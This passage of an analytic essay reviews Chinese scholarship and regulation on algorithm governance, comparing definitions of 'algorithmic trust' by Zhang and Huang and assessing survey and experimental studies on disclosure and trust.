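The protections mainly restrict companies. The recommendation rules place duties on providers of internet services, and Sheehan groups these duties into content, user rights and business practices. A police force or welfare office that scores people with its own internal software is not providing an internet service, so the duties do not apply to it.

The Personal Information Protection Law applies to state bodies, so in principle a citizen could invoke Article 24 against one. But the heavy fines are for companies. When a state body breaks the law, a higher authority or the data-protection regulator orders it to correct the problem and may discipline the officials responsible. After the Henan health-code scandal caused a public outcry, the disciplinary authorities in Zhengzhou punished five officials. This gave the victims some accountability, but it came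 from the party and the government disciplining their own people. Zhang Qingbo was still proposing a right to refuse automated government decisions in 2025, which suggests that the general law had not settled the matter.

Huang doesn't say whether Zhang's 2019 essay covers public bodies. Zhang was probably aware of the question, because Zhang later drew on Canadian practice, and Canada's assessment rule applies only to government.

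### Whether Zhang influenced the rules

The essay came out nearly two years before the first draft of the recommendation rules, and some of its themes reappear in the rules. This is weak evidence of influence, because many people were proposing similar things. In 2019, for example, Xu Feng was already recommending filing, explanation and third-party supervision.

According to Sheehan's history of the rules, the process began with the party's worries about online content, and mid-level officials, academics, journalists, engineers and company policy staff then shaped the text. A magazine article about delivery riders, which drew on research by Chinese labour sociologists, went viral in 2020, and within a year the outcry had led to the provisions on workers' schedules. Technology companies persuaded regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes". Chinese participants also studied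 foreign debates, including New York City's attempt to require transparency from its agencies.

Academics therefore had some influence as a group, and officials may have read Zhang's work. Showing that they did would require a drafter's account, a citation in an official document, or a provision whose wording first appeared in that work. The evidence that the riders' article influenced the rules is much stronger, because Sheehan can trace it from publication through public anger to a specific duty in them.

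## What it means to trust an algorithm

Zhang's title makes trust the goal of algorithm governance, but people who share that goal may want different things. "Algorithmic trust" (算法信任) can mean that people feel confident in a system, that it performs reliably, that it respects their rights, or that they can rely on institutions to check it. These usually support each other, but a company can create confidence without the other three by hiding its mistakes.

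### A lender that hides its mistakes

A hypothetical lender's software wrongly rejects 5 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid. The lender deletes complaints from its website and publishes only praise. The share of customers who say they have confidence in the lender rises from 60 to 80 per cent, although the software hasn't changed.

If trust is a feeling, the lender has increased it, and this would count as progress under a law aimed at trust. Judged by performance, nothing has improved, since 5 in 100 still get the wrong answer. Judged by people's rights, things have got worse, because rejected applicants now have less reason to suspect an error and contest it. If trust depends on institutions, the outcome depends on whether the auditor obtains the deleted complaints and exposes the lender, or reads only the website and vouches for it.

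Now suppose the software wrongly rejects only 5 in 10,000, far fewer than human loan officers do, and the lender still conceals the errors. The system performs well and the customers' confidence in it is accurate, yet many people would say the lender doesn't deserve their trust. Huang spends much of the 2025 article trying to identify what deserving trust requires besides good performance.

### Huang's argument

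Huang starts from the premise that law governs how people behave towards each other and can't govern a state of mind. If the law is to protect algorithmic trust, that trust must be a relationship in which people act. Huang identifies it as the relationship between a user who entrusts a task to an algorithm's provider and the provider who carries it out. This definition excludes the feeling of confidence. Huang adds that if trust were only a feeling, the law would have to approve of anything that increased it, including deceiving users and deleting bad news.

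Huang finds another view in the last pages of Zhang's essay, which equates trust with technical performance. Huang considers this better than treating trust as a feeling, because the law can require suppliers to guarantee performance. But Huang thinks it describes reliance, the attitude people have to tap water. An algorithm that learns and makes decisions is different, in Huang's view, because it can respond, or fail to respond, to what its users legitimately expect of it.

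One objection is that a program has no intentions of its own, so people can only rely on it, not trust it. Huang replies that software can have derived intentions, and that its makers build values into it when they choose its data and outputs. Huang doesn't want the law to treat software as a person, and accepts that trusting an algorithm currently means trusting a combined system of people and machines. This concession weakens the contrast with older technology, because an airline is also a system of people and machines that passengers can trust or distrust.

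Huang then turns to Zhang's standard on page 20, a trustworthy process that respects people's rights, and objects that nobody can fully inspect a black box and that trust always involves some uncertainty. A more modest version would check only the inputs and results, and call an algorithm trustworthy if enough of them were proper. Huang answers that people still distrust self-driving cars even if the cars are much safer than human drivers, and that an algorithm with good statistics can still have a bad purpose. The point about purpose is stronger, because the car example shows only that people can feel distrust despite the evidence, and Huang has already argued that the law doesn't protect feelings.

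The last candidate is trust in the institutions that govern algorithms, a view Huang attributes to another legal scholar, Ding Xiaodong. Huang agrees that algorithmic trust between strangers needs such institutions, but distinguishes what a thing needs from what it consists of. Life, for example, needs sunlight but isn't made of it. The people who write the rules must also already have some idea of what makes an algorithm trustworthy.

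The elements of Huang's own definition are capability, intention and knowledge. A user trusts an algorithm with a task when the user has good reason to believe that it can do the task and will do it for the user's purpose, and it has responded reasonably to the user on both points. Huang calls this a "responsive normative relationship" (回应性规范关系), meaning that the provider must answer to the user's legitimate expectations.

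Intention is the hardest element to define. Huang settles on a legal duty to pursue the user's purpose fairly and reciprocally. Huang doesn't require goodwill, since a shop that refused to sell alcohol to customers with a high "pregnancy prediction score" might mean well and still offend them. Under the legal duty, the shop could warn a customer who had agreed to such warnings and leave the decision to her. Keeping promises isn't enough, because a care robot that has promised to keep a patient with Alzheimer's disease indoors should still help the patient escape a fire.

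### Rights and audits as reasons to trust

Huang uses the knowledge element to reinterpret the two methods Zhang compares. Individual empowerment assumes people should gather and judge direct evidence about a system before trusting it. Philosophers call this internalism, because the person must possess the reasons for their trust. External accountability corresponds to externalism and lets people trust a system on indirect evidence, such as an expert's recommendation or a good record.

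Internalism asks too much of ordinary users. The problem with externalism is less obvious. An expert's approval is a good reason to trust a system only if it has some connection with how trustworthy the system is. Somebody has to judge that connection, and if users must do it, externalism also asks too much of them.

Huang solves this by accepting either kind of reason, provided users who depend on an expert have good grounds to think the expert has examined direct evidence. Providers would first have to offer users a simple way to see such evidence for themselves. Where that is too difficult or costly for users, providers would open their systems to experts, public audits and official supervision.

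This is the most useful part of the article for anyone designing institutions. A certificate would give customers a reason to trust the lender if they had grounds to believe that the auditor had tested actual decisions and read the deleted complaints, but not if the auditor, however respected, had relied on the website.

### Whether the criticism is fair

Zhang is not known to have answered Huang, so the following defence is one that could be made on Zhang's behalf.

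Huang attributes two different accounts of trust, as performance and as respect for rights, to Zhang's fourteen-page essay, and cites a single article by Yuan Kang for both of these and for trust as a feeling. It is more likely that Zhang and Yuan were listing things a good system of governance should secure, and that Huang read them as rival definitions, than that both writers were confused about what trust is. Two of Huang's five citations of Zhang's essay also misprint "algorithmic trust" in its title as "algorithmic responsibility". These errors don't show that Huang misread the argument, but they are a reason not to put much weight on the exact wording of the attributions.

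Wang Yi cites the same essay for the more practical idea that requirements for transparency, fairness and explanation should vary with the setting where an algorithm is used. This also suggests Zhang was designing institutions more than analysing a concept.

Such a design doesn't need a full definition of trust. Food-safety law works without a theory of trust because inspectors need only a standard for the food. But the designers have to know what would count as failure. If Zhang's aim were confidence alone, the lender would have achieved it. The lender does not meet the standard on page 20, because that standard concerns what the algorithm does to people, regardless of how they feel about it.

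Huang says the distinction between what trust needs and what it consists of matters in practice because legislators may adjust supporting rules to the circumstances, but the three elements must always be present. Yet Huang lets experts supply the knowledge when users can't, so this element also varies. Huang ends up recommending rights for users backed by outside supervision, which are close to the tools Zhang was comparing in 2019. Huang's real addition is intention. A duty to serve the customer's purpose fairly might stop a hotel site from using very accurate software to overcharge its regular customers, but a performance guarantee wouldn't.

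Huang's definition also has a gap, because it covers only users who choose to entrust a task to a provider. Huang insists that without choice there is only reliance, not trust. Bank customers in Henan didn't entrust anything to the health-code system, and Eric Loomis didn't choose the program that scored him. A law built around users' choice to entrust a task would fit a shopping app better than a court or a police force. Rights and outside checks can protect people who never had a choice, which is a good reason not to make trust in Huang's sense the only aim.

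### Whether better governance raises trust

Zhang's title implies that better governance will lead to more trust. An Jincheng makes a narrower claim, that greater trust is one of the benefits of transparency. Chinese researchers have tested parts of this idea, mostly by measuring how confident people feel. For instance, Sun Yujia and colleagues divide consumers' trust in algorithms into a general disposition to trust, trust that depends on the situation, and trust learned from experience.

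For their survey in December 2021, Xu Ke and Cheng sent out 15 million questionnaires through a questionnaire site and the payment app Alipay, and received 6,941 valid answers. Two-thirds of the respondents were men. Xu Ke and Cheng argue that the respondents were varied enough in age, region, income and education to be informative, but people who answer such a questionnaire may well care more about algorithms than others do.

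About 56 per cent of the respondents had little or no idea whether companies used algorithms, and 65 per cent didn't know much about what the algorithms did or why. Even so, 79 per cent thought algorithms put users' rights at risk, and 60 per cent thought personalised recommendations invaded their privacy. Only 7 per cent saw no need for companies to explain their algorithms, and 76 per cent wanted a human to review a result they disputed. Respondents clearly wanted the protections that legal scholars were proposing, but many hadn't used those that already existed. More than half had never reported harmful content to a company, and two-thirds of those who had done so saw no less of it afterwards.

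The survey slightly supports the idea that understanding reduces distrust. Among respondents who knew more about companies' algorithms, 76 per cent saw a risk to users' rights, compared with 82 per cent of those who knew less. But better-educated respondents were more inclined to restrict what companies did with their data, so knowledge may make people more selective without making them more trusting. None of the questions Xu Ke and Cheng describe was about trust itself. They collected the answers before the 2022 recommendation rules took effect, and planned a later survey to measure the rules' effect.

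Sun Yuan, Mi Jianing and Liu Luning (2024) tested how explaining an algorithm affects its perceived trustworthiness in *志愿服务中算法透明度对感知可信度的影响*. They built an imitation of a real volunteering app and randomly assigned 885 people to three versions. One version recommended activities without an explanation. The other two first showed a page saying that the algorithm considered distance and time. In one, the page also said that the algorithm gave priority to activities that benefited volunteers themselves, and in the other, to activities that benefited other people. The researchers then removed 265 responses, some because the person had misremembered what the algorithm gave priority to.

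Participants rated the app on a seven-point scale. The unexplained version scored 5.36, the one that favoured volunteers 5.81, and the one that favoured others 5.57. Responses differed greatly between types of volunteer. Those who volunteered for their own benefit rated the app about 0.7 points higher when told it favoured volunteers, and no higher when told it favoured others. Those who volunteered to help others responded to both explanations, but more to the one that matched their motive. People seem to have welcomed an algorithm whose stated aim matched their own, which fits Huang's emphasis on intention.

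The result is weaker than it looks. One of the three questions behind the rating was whether the app cared about the participant's purpose in volunteering, so a matching explanation was almost certain to raise the score. Participants also had no way to check the explanation, so a false one would presumably have worked just as well, as it would for the lender.

Wang Ge, Xiang Li and Zhang Zhejun (2025) came even closer to the lender's case in *算法特征披露何以影响公众决策偏好*, an experiment on disclosing an algorithm's features. They asked 1,356 people, recruited to match China's adult population under 60 by age, sex and region, to imagine feeling ill at night and consulting a free online service called I-Doctor. Each person chose between two versions of the service three times, which gave 8,136 descriptions to analyse. The versions differed in the stage at which they used AI, AI's share of the work and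 of the responsibility, and the satisfaction rate, if any, that the service reported.

People were 10 percentage points more likely to choose a service in which AI did a quarter of the work than one run entirely by doctors, but 23 points less likely to choose one in which AI did everything. Responsibility followed the same pattern. People were 8 points more likely to choose a service when AI bore a quarter of the responsibility and 16 points less likely when it bore all of it. These figures are better evidence of which service people want than of the effect of disclosure, because every version stated who did the work and who was responsible.

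The researchers compared disclosure with giving no information only for the satisfaction rate. Reporting a rate of 90 per cent made people 11 points more likely to choose the service, and reporting a rate of 20 per cent made them 9 points less likely. Both rates made the service seem more transparent. The high rate also raised trust by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the low rate had no clear effect on trust.

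Wang Ge and colleagues recommend that public bodies explain what their algorithms can and can't do. They also recommend publishing good performance data and withholding poor data, so that people don't doubt the algorithm's ability. This advice follows naturally from treating trust as something to maximise. It is sound if the aim is to increase acceptance, but it is a bad rule for a medical service, whose patients need to know about poor results more than good ones.

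Another experiment in the same journal issue suggests that the feeling of trust may depend little on quality. Li Shuting and Qiu Qian (2025), in *当AI成为“公仆”* ("When AI Becomes a 'Public Servant'"), compared digital assistants for government services. People trusted the government more when the assistant was designed to show emotion than when it kept to the task, although they thought both kinds equally competent.

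None of this research tests whether law raises trust. The experimenters changed the information a system gave about itself, but nobody compared independently audited systems with unaudited ones, or enforceable rights with unenforceable ones. The share of responsibility in the I-Doctor experiment comes closest, but a program can't pay compensation, and participants had to guess what it would mean for one to be "responsible." A better test would tell some participants that a regulator could inspect the system and order refunds, and would include a group facing a regulator with a poor record. Without that group, researchers couldn't tell whether people were responding to a good regulator or just to the mention of one.

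### Trustworthiness as the purpose of a law

Wang Yi, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would write the goal into legislation. Wang argues in a 2026 article that debates about AI law are stuck in a contest between efficiency, safety and innovation, and that trustworthiness can reconcile the three. Companies that trust each other share data at lower cost, users who expect compensation for harm will tolerate small risks, and investors who trust the rules to stay stable will fund uncertain research. The first article of Wang's proposed statute would therefore name a trustworthy order for the use of AI as a purpose of the law, along with protecting people's rights and the technology's healthy development.

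The rest of the statute would cover algorithms, data, the people and companies responsible, and the regulators. High-risk algorithms would need official review, while ordinary ones would only have to be filed after launch and then monitored. Outside assessors would test for discrimination. The operator of a system that served the public would usually be liable for harm it caused, even without proof of fault. A company whose algorithm had discriminated would have to compensate the victims, publish a plan to correct the problem and invite outsiders to monitor it.

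These measures are sensible, but the new purpose doesn't remove the conflict between values as fully as Wang suggests. Suppose a hospital must choose between a more accurate diagnostic model and one that doctors can explain to patients. Accuracy and explainability are both reasons to trust a model, so somebody still has to weigh one against the other. Wang proposes fitting the rules to the risk and the setting, which is a reasonable way to weigh them.

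Wang also moves between trustworthiness, which belongs to the system, and trust, which belongs to the public. The difference matters most in the proposal that regulators measure users' trust through surveys, complaints and outside assessments, and supervise highly trusted companies less strictly. The lender that deleted its complaints would do well in the surveys and could earn lighter supervision. Wang would also count how well a company protects rights and discloses information, which might expose the lender. A safer rule would treat low trust as grounds for an inspection without exempting companies for being highly trusted.
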